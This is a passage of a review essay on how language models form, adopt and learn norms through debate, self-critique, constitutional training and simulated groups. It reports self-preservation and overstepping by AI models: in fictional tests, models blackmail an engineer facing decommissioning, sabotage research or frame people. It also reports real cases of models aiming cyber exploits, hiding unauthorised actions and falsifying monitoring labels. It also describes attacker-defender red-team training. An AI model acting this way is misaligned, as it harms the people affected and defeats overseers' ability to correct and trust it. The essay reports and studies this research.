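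Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Free-MAD*, discuss an extreme form of this that earlier researchers had named *silent agreement*. Agents start with different opinions but never voice their objections, and the group settles on a wrong answer. Cui and colleagues model the pull of the group with a formula for the chance that an agent gives answer r:

P(r) = P_alone(r) × e^(β × S(r)) / Z

P_alone is the chance that the agent would give the answer without peers, S measures how well the answer matches what the peers said, β is the strength of conformity, and Z makes the chances add up to 1. Suppose an agent alone would give the right answer 60 per cent of the time and a particular wrong one 40 per cent, and all its peers choose the wrong one. If S is 1 for the wrong answer and 0 for the right one, a β of 1 raises the chance of the wrong answer to 64 per cent, and a β of −1 lowers it to 20 per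 cent.

Cui and colleagues try to make β negative by warning the agents in a prompt that some of their peers may be adversaries, and telling them to change an answer only if it is clearly mistaken. They also replace the final vote with a score that covers the whole debate. An answer gains points when an agent adopts it and loses points when an agent abandons it, with less weight on later rounds. They report better accuracy on eight benchmarks after only one round of debate.

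But a negative β makes popularity count against an answer even when it is right. In the example above, if the peers had all chosen the right answer, a β of −1 would cut the agent's chance of giving it from 60 to 36 per cent. Cui and colleagues accept that their agents can become too stubborn on easy questions, and suggest switching between the two modes depending on the task.

*From Debate to Decision* leaves the agents unchanged but does not treat their agreement as proof. It can check even a unanimous answer with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past cases to produce a set of answers meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

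Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, went furthest in making agents hard to persuade. They wanted to simulate the coalition talks that followed the 2019 Flemish election, and argued that human feedback had made models too neutral and agreeable to play politicians. So they trained a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 on each party's manifesto, rewarding partisan answers over neutral or opposing ones, and supplied passages from the manifesto during the talks as limits on what the agent could concede. This prevents an agent from dropping its party's core promises just to be agreeable, but also from changing them in response to a good argument. In Piaget's terms, the method replaces conformity to peers with obedience to a firmer authority. The agent playing the largest party also drafts the agreement and decides whether the others have accepted it.

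### What groups of models decide about moral dilemmas

A moral dilemma has no agreed correct answer, so researchers can measure how discussion changes a group's judgment but not whether the change is a mistake. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Working alone, each model first rated how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good, on a scale from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of the model discussed the same dilemmas for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment. Afterwards, each copy reflected privately and gave a final rating.

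In groups, the models became more willing to accept harm to one person for the benefit of several. The shift was clear in personal dilemmas, such as pushing somebody to their death to save five others, where being in a group raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80 per cent (coefficient 0.594). Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch with the same result. All six models shifted, Gemma 3 the most, though GPT-4.1 shifted reliably only in groups of three.

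Human groups shift in the same direction, and the best recent evidence suggests that this happens because discussion makes people more sensitive to consequences. The models varied more. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when the benefit was large, while Llama 3.3 also became more accepting of some actions with the worst overall outcome. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Keshmirian and colleagues, for example, report that groups showed more impartial concern for everyone's welfare, but their estimates of this effect are negative for five of the six individual models.

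The copies in each group had the same training and presumably similar values, so the shift cannot come simply from a majority persuading a minority with different values. It may not even require discussion, because the solo models did not get six rounds to reconsider, and longer reflection might have changed their judgments too. Whatever the cause, testing one copy of a model does not show how several copies will judge the same case together. A developer who wants a medical assistant never to sacrifice one patient for others would have to test it in groups as well as alone.

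### Is this consent?

For Piaget, equals consent to a rule when they understand the reasons for it and could have refused. An agent comes close to this when it changes its answer because a peer has found its arithmetic mistake, but not when it changes because it is outnumbered, even if it writes that the others convinced it.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined what happens inside models that give in to a majority on questions that need an intermediate fact, called a *bridge*. For example, to name the currency of the country where a composer was born, a model must first work out the country. If its peers' answer is based on a different country, the model may adopt that answer. In three of the four models tested, agents that had adopted their peers' answer still represented their original bridge internally, alongside the one behind the peers' answer. Artificially strengthening the original bridge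 restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma, although the bridge was about as easy to detect in Gemma.

This is some evidence that the agents had changed what they said without giving up the premise behind it. It is not conclusive, since a person who has been persuaded can also remember what they used to think. *Silent Dissent* itself describes the finding as a represented premise rather than a belief. But the finding does mean that researchers cannot assume every agent that changes its answer has been persuaded. Withholding disagreement also makes discussion less useful, according to *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026).

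The moral discussions also suggest that agreement among models is a poor sign that any of them has accepted a norm because of the reasons given for it. Keshmirian and colleagues analysed the arguments for features that make people more utilitarian, such as a focus on harm or a less emotional tone, but these did not explain the models' shift. The models' ratings changed even though their wording resembled that of people who are unreceptive to other views. The arguments may still have persuaded the models in some way that the analysis missed.

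### After the debate ends

In most of these experiments, debate could not have a lasting effect on the models, because that would have required training them on it. Du, Wynn, Keshmirian and their colleagues left the models' parameters unchanged, so a model that conceded a point in one debate would start the next with no record of the argument. Even the private ratings came from copies that had just taken part in the discussion.

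Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, did this for mathematics. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem.
2. The researchers select two of them, ideally ones that reach the two most common answers.
3. The model reads both and writes several new solutions.
4. Training rewards every correct solution, whether the model wrote it before or after reading the pair.

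They compared a model with eight billion parameters that trained this way with one that practised mathematics without debate. When five copies of the ordinary model debated for one round, their average accuracy on four benchmarks fell slightly, from 54.2 to 53.6 per cent. With five copies of the debate-trained model, it rose from 56.7 to 61.6 per cent. The debate-trained model was also better alone, at 56.3 per cent compared with 52.7, so some of what it had learned helped even without debate. Some of this improvement may be due to extra practice, since it wrote more solutions to each problem.

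More debate soon stops helping, even after this training. Agents that read each other's work give more similar answers, so their votes contain less independent information. If ρ is the correlation between their answers, N agents are equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

The method resembles self-critique, because the model wrote both competing solutions and there is no opponent to reply. It also depends on an answer key. A model that accepts a bad argument about a sum loses its reward, which teaches it to tell good arguments from popular ones. No such key exists for questions like whether a therapist should break a client's confidence. Anantaprayoon and colleagues instead used a judge's score, which the negotiators could earn even if the worse argument prevailed.

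## Self-critique and training on reasons

In *self-critique*, a model criticises and revises its own output, and researchers use the results as training data. Norms have no answer key, so the model usually judges its output against a list of written principles.

### A critic with sixteen principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They called their list of principles a constitution partly to make the point that anyone developing a general AI system has to choose principles to govern it, even if those principles stay hidden.

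They began with a model that had learned from human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The first stage goes as follows, with their own example:

1. The model receives a request meant to draw out harmful content. A user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model cheerfully recommends an app (a made-up one).
2. An instruction based on one of 16 principles, picked at random, tells the model to find what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and is possibly illegal.
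3. A second instruction tells the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking and mentions the risk of legal trouble.
4. The model repeats the second and third steps, with a new random principle each time, until it has four revisions.
5. The researchers take a model fresh from pre-training and fine-tune it on the original requests paired with the revised answers, plus ordinary helpful answers. They leave the criticisms out.

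The second stage replaces human ratings of harm with *AI feedback*, but still uses human ratings of helpfulness. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. Another model, usually one that has only been pre-trained, reads both along with a principle, such as to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probability it assigns to each answer becomes the training label, so if it gives answer A a probability of 0.7, the reward model learns to prefer A with a probability of about 0.7 rather than 1. The rest works as in ordinary RLHF.

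Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human ratings of harm. It also rarely gave stock refusals, and explained its objections instead. But the comparison favoured it, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. The ratings used to train the rival model had been collected earlier, under instructions that probably led people to reward evasion. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions to the raters, which would also have improved ordinary RLHF.

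Too much of this training made the model preachy. It became overly harsh toward people who made harmful requests, or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its refusals. When one user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model correctly said no and then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were.

### Who is the critic?

In the first stage, the same model writes and critiques the answer, so the two roles seem equal, but the authority comes from the principles. The model had no part in writing these and cannot reject one or propose another. Bai and colleagues chose them in what they admit was a fairly ad hoc way, and thought that a larger group of stakeholders should redo them for real use.

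When Bai and colleagues skipped the criticism and told the model only to rewrite its answer, small models produced somewhat more harmful revisions, but large models did about as well as they did with it. Many of the largest model's criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers, so they evidently didn't depend on the criticism being right. The model also sometimes wrote a criticism where it should have written a revision, until the researchers put examples in the prompt.

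This makes Constitutional AI unlike an argument between children, where a bad objection gets an answer. It is closer to the stage Piaget placed between his two moralities, in which a child applies an adult's rule to cases the adult never mentioned. The model applied sixteen principles to more than 180,000 requests, but the principles still came from someone else. The MATRIX simulations used no written principles and relied on what the model had learned in pre-training.

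### Marking one's own work

Two methods from 2024 give the model a larger part in its own training. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the *self-rewarding* models proposed by Yuan and colleagues, which score their own answers and then train to raise the scores. In *self-play fine-tuning*, a model trains to favour human-written answers over those of its own previous version. Cai and colleagues class this as repeated self-distillation, in which the model keeps learning from its own earlier output.

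Self-play fine-tuning uses human-written answers as an outside standard. A self-rewarding model relies only on its own judgments, so it can reward its own errors. If it scores flattery as kindness, it will learn to produce more flattering answers, and nothing in the procedure will correct the error.

Kuba and colleagues, at Meta, ran into a related problem, but there an outside judge made the mistake and the model's own judgment helped to correct it. They had a small Llama model write tasks for itself and then attempt them, while a separate reward model scored the attempts. In its role as task-setter, the model earned the negative of the average score:

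task-setter's reward = −(average score of the answers)

The task-setter received a higher reward for a task whose answers averaged 2 points than for one whose answers averaged 5, so the tasks got harder. After 1,000 rounds, the model was generating tasks such as designing a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank. Some runs degenerated. With one reward model, the Llama model began answering most questions in Python code, even where code clearly didn't help.

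To fix this, the researchers had the original, untrained version of the model grade each exchange from 0 to 7 and added this grade to both rewards. Training then stayed stable for as long as they ran it. This probably worked because the original version did not change during training and its flaws differed from the reward model's, so using both could be more reliable than using one alone.

The model's grade is still not a judgment about norms. Two of the seven criteria concern whether the task is clear, and the rest concern whether the answer is understandable, complete, well written and likely to please the user. None covers whether the answer is true or whether following it would hurt anybody, so a false but well-written answer could get full marks.

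### Attackers and defenders

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) applies self-play to safety with a method called *Self-RedTeam*. One model is trained in two roles at once. As attacker, it writes requests intended to draw out harmful answers, and as defender, it responds to them. A separate judge model determines the rewards. The more usual approach trains only the defender, against a fixed set of attacks that it can get used to. An attacker that keeps learning keeps producing cases the defender hasn't seen. Cai and colleagues think this supply of difficult cases is the main benefit of such games.

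This is practice for the second of the four tests of a norm's robustness, pressure from someone in the conversation. Writing new attacks made training take 44 to 48 per cent longer than training the defender alone.

The choice of judge still affected the results. When the researchers switched to a newer, more capable judge without changing the game, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters improved on 8 of 11 safety measures, with an average relative gain of 4.0 per cent. They take this as evidence that the method is robust to the choice of judge. That is a fair reading, since the gain is small, but both judges were built to recognise unsafe content, so the comparison shows little about what the model would learn from a judge with a mistaken standard of safety. El and Zou's models learned from an audience with the wrong priorities, and most became less honest.

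The attacker and defender are also unusual peers, because the attacker succeeds when the defender breaks the rule, and neither role allows for judging whether the rule is a good one.

### An argument inside one model

In the methods described so far, researchers assigned the roles. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that something like a conversation can develop without such instruction. They studied *reasoning models*, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer. In this reasoning, they found exchanges between different perspectives, with questions, checks and attempts to resolve disagreements. They call such an exchange a *society of thought*.

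In controlled experiments, the researchers then trained base models (models that had not yet had this further training) and rewarded them only for accurate reasoning. Conversational behaviour increased by itself. Models first fine-tuned on reasoning written as a conversation also improved considerably faster than models fine-tuned on monologues. Evans and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study, write that deliberately strengthening the conversation showed it was a cause of the better accuracy, not just a by-product.

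This is good evidence that arguing helps a model find the right answer, even when it argues only with itself. It suggests that a model's own reasoning may give it some of the benefit Piaget saw in a partner who objects, namely the habit of comparing viewpoints. But it is hardly evidence about norms. The researchers rewarded accuracy, so an exchange was useful if it led to the right answer, and a model could use the same skill to plan a fraud more carefully. The perspectives also have no separate interests, so none of them can be cheated or walk away, and they have no rule to agree on.

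A model can also consider an objection without respecting it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) quote the kind of reasoning a model produces when, in a fictional scenario, it faces decommissioning and has learned of an engineer's affair. The model notes that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail, but it calls the matter an "ethical gray area", cites the high stakes, and prefers the goal it has been given.

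### Teaching the reasons from above

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to stop such behaviour, and their method is the strongest alternative to peer-like training. The developer keeps authority over the rules but teaches the model the reasons for them.

Their main tests put a model in fictional situations where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, did so 22 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples. The table gives sizes in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

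| Training examples | Size | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the model also discussing its ethics and values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row shows the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the test, but training on them still had only a small effect. The researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the examples in the third row, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training so that the model would learn to reason this way without them.

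The last row is the most surprising. In its examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight, and asks the model what to do. The model only gives advice, without acting or using tools. Training on this advice still improved the model's conduct when it faced a dilemma itself, and needed about one twenty-eighth as much data as the larger set of test-like dilemmas.

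Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the advice. It drafted an answer, reread the exchange alongside the relevant part of its constitution (by now a long statement of how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why), and rewrote the answer to fit. When the researchers left out this rewrite, misconduct was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent. As in Constitutional AI, the model critiqued its own work under written principles and improved by training on the corrected version. But Bai and colleagues discarded the criticisms and trained only on the revised answers, whereas here the model was meant to learn mainly from the explanation.

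Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits for a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misconduct in these audits, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on such dilemmas can therefore leave a developer worse off, because the test no longer reveals the misconduct, most of which remains.

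The researchers also trained a model on a third kind of material, even less like the tests, which consisted of documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit survived later reinforcement learning, which makes this one of the few results on the fourth test of robustness, further training. The test was a gentle one, because the later training also rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded, as it was in the coin games that Piche and colleagues set up.

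### Reasons, or a better character to play?

These results may mean that the model understood why blackmail is wrong, or the stories may have worked by giving it a nicer character to play. The second explanation draws on the researchers' own view that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way AIs behave in science fiction. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers don't know whether the characters' reasoning was necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would have been enough.

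The comparison between the second and third rows of the table is also confounded. To produce the better examples, the model was given extra instructions to reason, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the examples may have differed in attitude as well as in explanation. The improvement is large and the advice result is hard to explain as memorisation, but "the model learned the reasons" is still an interpretation.

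Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was a general remark in a statement of research plans, without percentages to compare with those of Kutasov and colleagues. But Lindsey was considering newer and more capable models, and cited cases outside fiction in which Claude and other systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. In July 2026, Anthropic had also published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI.

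The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the most obvious kind of training generalised badly and that better material was much more effective. It is still unclear how much better material helps in situations nobody thought to test. Anthropic had used their methods on every Claude model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, so the misconduct by later models occurred despite those methods, though it might have been more common without them.

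Lindsey also noted that it may become harder to check whether a model acts for the right reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what a model writes may reveal less and less about why it acted. Kutasov and colleagues had trained Claude to give users good explanations, but a model, like a person, can give a good explanation that differs from the actual cause of its action.

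### Can reasons do the work of equality?

Piaget thought that dealing with equals leads children to see the point of a rule. He thought it also makes the rule their own, because the children could have refused it.

Teaching can plausibly supply the first. In the studies of children, too, engaging with reasons seemed to matter more than equal standing. But those children were responding to another person, whereas a model that trains on explanations of its constitution takes no part in a discussion about it and can't get a clause changed by finding a flaw in the argument.

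One of the extra instructions that Kutasov and colleagues used describes an AI that argues loudly for changing a rule it finds unjust but leaves the decision to humans. There are good reasons for this arrangement as long as nobody can reliably tell a model with better values from one with worse values and a good argument. In Piaget's terms, the arrangement is still heteronomous, however well the model understands the rule.

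It is harder to say whether that makes the norm less durable. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model does not fully identify with the character. A norm learned as part of one character may lapse when the model plays another, which would fit what happened when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

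A model that had negotiated its rules might show a smaller gap or the same one. The negotiation and debate experiments did not test this, and no one has yet trained one model on the same dilemmas both with an opponent who objects and with an explanatory text.

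## Can models pick up the norms of an unfamiliar group?

Kutasov and colleagues taught a model its norms by explaining them, but most groups never explain their norms. A new employee learns which mugs belong to whom by watching colleagues, or by taking the wrong one and seeing how they react. *Normative competence* is the ability to infer from behaviour and sanctions what a group permits, and to act on it. Placing a model among peers can teach it little if it cannot interpret their reactions.

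Two studies have directly tested whether models can pick up an unfamiliar group's norms. *NormGym* places a model in a simulated café with a hidden rule, and *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) places one in a debate.

### Why the rules are silly

Both studies use rules that a model is unlikely to have read about, such as a queue that has to zigzag or an invented word that has to end every message. Familiar norms would be a weak test, because a model that joins the back of an ordinary queue may have worked out that this group queues, or it may be drawing on the many descriptions of queues in its training text.

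Researchers call these *silly rules*. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) contrasts them with *important rules*, which directly affect people's welfare. Real societies enforce many silly rules, including dress codes and forms of greeting. The 2018 paper proves that if silly rules impose no burden, groups with more of them do better. Each rule gives members another chance to see whether the group still enforces its rules. A new employee can find out by watching a colleague get told off about a mug, without having to wait for a theft. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) found that silly rules also help artificial agents learn to follow and enforce rules.

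Such a test doesn't measure a model's values, though. Several of the rules in NormGym assign seats or exits by shirt colour, and a newcomer gets full marks for following them, even though that means segregating itself. A model that was very good at picking up norms could learn a cruel rule as easily as a harmless one.

### Two hundred steps in a café

NormGym has 50 hidden norms. Some restrict where an agent may go, for example by forbidding the left-hand door. Others govern when it may move, what shape the queue takes, or who gets which seat. The test goes as follows:

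1. The model enters a café, drawn as a grid, that already has its own customers. It has a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving.
2. Nothing physically prevents the model from breaking the norm. But a violation costs 20 points, as much as it earns for completing both parts of the task, and a red X marks the offender for everyone to see. At least one of the other customers doesn't know the norm either, so the model can also learn from somebody else's mistakes.
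3. At each of 200 steps, the model chooses a move and writes down its current best guess at the norm.
4. The researchers then freeze the last guess and test the model in new situations, three in the café and three in another place, such as a library. They arrange each one so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

To succeed, the model has to finish the whole task without a single violation.

| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new place | Task completion in the café, ignoring violations |
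|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Four small open models | 0 to 3.3% | 0 to 4.0% | 3.0 to 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| People (best result for each norm) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm rather than following it. Encouragingly, scores dropped only slightly in new places. Once a model had a good idea of the norm, it could usually apply it elsewhere, which is the first of the four tests of a norm's robustness.

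The human figure overstates how well a typical person does, because the table counts only the best performance on each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so each best performance is picked from about four attempts. The figure shows that people can solve the puzzles, but not that an average person would beat Claude Opus 5.

Punishment alone was a poor way to teach the norms. The researchers also trained small neural networks from scratch, one for each norm, by rewarding them for reaching goals and penalising violations and collisions. Without the penalties, the networks completed nearly every task in the café and mostly ignored the norm. With the penalties, the networks completed 10.7 or 16.0 per cent of the tasks, depending on the design. They stood still on more than half of all steps, and in about a fifth of the test rounds they never moved.

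### Learning from one's own punishment

The language models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the norm and seeing others break it. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after others' violations, and hardly at all when they watched others comply. Most human participants said they relied on what others did at least as much as on their own mistakes.

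In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that nobody may move within six squares of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without penalty. Sanctions in NormGym are immediate and automatic, so in principle a single deliberate move of this kind disproves the rule. The model gave up its theory only when it was penalized for one of its own moves.

The setup may explain part of this pattern. The model could read about the sanctions it received in the text of the prompt, but other agents' sanctions appeared only as a red X in the picture. Its memory also covered only the last ten steps and a few earlier ones that had ended in a sanction. But 173 moves in 56 steps is about three per step, so at any moment its memory would have held about thirty moves that contradicted the theory.

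This is a problem for the idea that models can learn norms from their peers. If a model learns mainly from its own penalties, it will learn little from well-behaved peers that it couldn't learn from a judge's score. By contrast, children at the marble run in Göckeritz and colleagues' experiment could learn from what the experts did and said, before making any mistakes of their own.

### Can training improve it?

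NormGym also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL with four billion parameters, in this skill, using 33 of the norms for training and the other 17 for testing. The best results came from training it both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the rule. Success on the unfamiliar norms rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent, or seven of 51 test rounds.

The model improved at the skills it practised. When it trained only on judging other agents' moves, its accuracy at that task rose from 53.4 per cent, close to chance, to 79.9 per cent. But this version still failed every full test, and none of the training made the models much better at revising their guesses after watching others. The researchers also trained separately on each family of norms, so even the 13.7 per cent comes from new rules of a type the model had already practised. Larger models might gain more from the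 same exercises, but the researchers did not train any.

### Joining a debate without knowing the password

In ordinary debate between models, every participant can read the others' reasoning. Wynn and colleagues made this access depend on following a hidden norm. Two agents running on GPT-5 nano knew the norm, and a newcomer running on the smaller Gemma 3 4B did not. All three worked on 50 difficult exam questions. If the newcomer's message followed the norm, the others shared their reasoning, which made its answers more accurate. Otherwise, they replied "No response."

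The 48 norms include adding a lightning-bolt emoji, writing exactly three paragraphs, ending with the word "klomble", and replacing every "and" with "drendal". The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more and more as the questions went on. This resembles how people exclude each other, since they rarely explain why.

A newcomer that could only remember its last ten debates almost never learned the norm, even when a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, took its place. Wynn and colleagues then added *normative modules*, in which a second model edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

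- Direct edit makes the message resemble the other agents' conversations, without stating a rule.
- Infer and edit first writes down the rule those conversations seem to follow, then applies it.
- The contrastive module compares messages from agents who know the norm with newcomer messages that met with silence.
- The theory-of-mind module estimates what each of the other agents believes the norm to be, and combines these estimates into one guess.

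The modules helped a great deal, but unevenly. Direct edit did best, with messages following the norm 61 per cent of the time on average. Infer and edit reached 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B but only 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. Adding a symbol or a fixed phrase was fairly easy, while using a word an exact number of times was very hard. With Qwen3 8B, direct edit followed a rule to open messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but followed the same rule for "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time. Only the nonsense word differed, so the module can hardly have been following a general understanding of what the group wanted.

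Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need a dedicated mechanism for learning norms, but the prompts may explain at least some of the difference more simply. The prompt for the newcomer with only a memory and no module didn't mention a hidden rule. It only encouraged the newcomer to restart the discussion if others seemed unwilling to talk. The prompts for the three modules that infer a rule did mention a rule, and direct edit had instructions to match the others' style. A fairer comparison would have told the newcomer without a module that the group had an unspoken rule. Some of the modules' failures may also come from their prompts, since the contrastive module's editing instructions forbade special characters even though many of the norms required a symbol or an emoji.

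### Copying everything, in case it matters

Real groups have some habits that nobody enforces, so Wynn and colleagues gave the established agents quirks of this kind. For example, one agent might keep using the word "velmish" for no reason. A competent newcomer should copy the norm and ignore the quirks.

Modules that followed the norm better also copied more quirks. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The module inferred this, but it also inferred that every message needed a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish", and it made up a purpose for each. The lightning bolt supposedly marked paragraphs, and the star marked secondary points in lists.

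Wynn and colleagues then made copying harder by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. A newcomer that had learned the norm would have dropped the sonnet and kept the lightning bolt. Instead, accuracy and norm-following both fell in nearly every case, and by more than half when the module ran on Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models used for the modules.

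The researchers had asked for some of this copying. They instructed direct edit to make messages consistent with the patterns in earlier conversations, and a star or a "velmish" is such a pattern. The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules are better evidence, because the researchers instructed them to look for what separated the insiders from the newcomer, and they still copied, though less.

NormGym's own check on imitation, with a much larger model, gave a milder result. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still scored 100 per cent on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the real rule about which door to use. Claude Opus 5 also tended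 to over-interpret. In its final guesses, 43 per cent of the separate rules were neither stated nor implied by the norm. For one queue, it correctly described where to stand but also invented an exit route and several no-go areas. In the café, this excess caution often adds only a few extra steps, but it is a bigger drawback under a 200-word limit.

### Children copy pointless actions too

Developmental psychologists call this *over-imitation*. A child who watches an adult tap a box three times and then open it will often tap the box too, although the tapping does nothing. According to research reviewed by Wynn and colleagues, children do this largely because they think it is how one is supposed to open the box. Over-imitation can therefore be a sign of normative competence. It also somewhat resembles Piaget's unilateral respect, since the child assumes that an adult's odd behaviour must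 have a point.

But in a 2016 experiment that Wynn and colleagues cite, preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying meant a material loss. Wynn and colleagues regard this selectivity as the crucial difference between children and their models, which kept copying even when it used up words they needed for the answer.

The comparison between children and models is only suggestive, because nobody has given them the same task. The preschoolers with the box did not also have to solve a university-level exam question, as the models did. Most of the models behind the modules in Wynn and colleagues' study were also small.

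### A group that will not negotiate

The newcomer cannot influence the rule in either study. The other customers in NormGym follow a script, and the two debaters know the norm from their prompts and enforce it. The norms never change, and nobody gives a reason for them. On the three questions applied to every training method, the group can impose its rule, does not have to answer objections, and cannot change the rule by consent, so for the newcomer it is much like a single strict adult.

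Both studies therefore measure how well a model adapts to a group's existing rule, as the newcomers at the marble run had to do. A few researchers have instead let models make their own rules.

### Five agents and a shrinking lake

The closest attempt is by Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*. Five agents fish in a shared lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish a round or must draw on its savings. An agent that runs out of both starves. After each catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's capacity:

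next stock = min(capacity, 2 × (stock − catch))

If a lake with a capacity of 100 is full and the agents take 35, the remaining 65 would double to 130, more than enough to refill the lake. The agents could take up to 50 and the lake would still refill.

In the governed version, agents discuss what to do and can propose laws written as short computer programs. A law can cap catches, transfer savings, or fine or expel members. Software tests each proposal and previews its effects before the agents vote. If a majority approves, the law applies automatically in every later round. In the ungoverned version, the agents can talk but not make laws. Rehm ran each version 40 times, across eight models, on three kinds of lake.

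| Lake | Largest sustainable catch in the end | Five agents need | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

A group survived if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it expelled members. Making laws seems to have helped groups survive when there were enough fish for everyone, but the evidence is weak, because the p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. When fish were scarce, laws made almost no difference.

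The smallest lake can feed four agents but not five, and the agents often responded by proposing expulsions. Across all three lakes, bills whose preview named a victim made up 17 per cent of proposals, but fewer than 2 per cent of them passed, compared with 35 per cent of catch limits. On the smallest lake, about three-quarters of these bills were harsher than necessary because they would have expelled two or more agents at once. When Rehm gave the group 100 units of common savings at the start, survival rose to 27.5 per cent, nearly always because the agents voted to share the money and kept everybody.

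### How firm is a model's consent?

The votes of Rehm's voters depended heavily on how the question was put. In a controlled replay, Rehm changed only the timing of the expulsion that one law would cause. The law received 8 per cent of votes when the preview showed a named agent leaving at once, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would come in some later crisis, so that the preview showed nothing. Two-thirds of voters mentioned the expulsion when explaining their vote on the delayed law, so most had noticed what it would do.

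Adding a single sentence had an even larger effect. When there were too few fish, agents voted for their own expulsion 91 per cent of the time after a reminder of their duty to the community, but only 2.5 per cent after advice to look after themselves. More than 90 per cent of ballots recorded an ethical concern whichever sentence was added, so agents regularly expressed the same worry but voted in opposite ways.

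People are also kinder to a named victim than to an unnamed one, so the models may have learned some of this from humans. But if support for a rule can go from almost none to almost unanimous while the rule and the facts stay the same, a majority vote is no better evidence of real consent than the agreement that models reached in the moral discussions. Rehm's agents also had not chosen their constitution. They could pass laws but could not change the voting system or give themselves powers that the software lacked.

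### Laws that nobody has to live under

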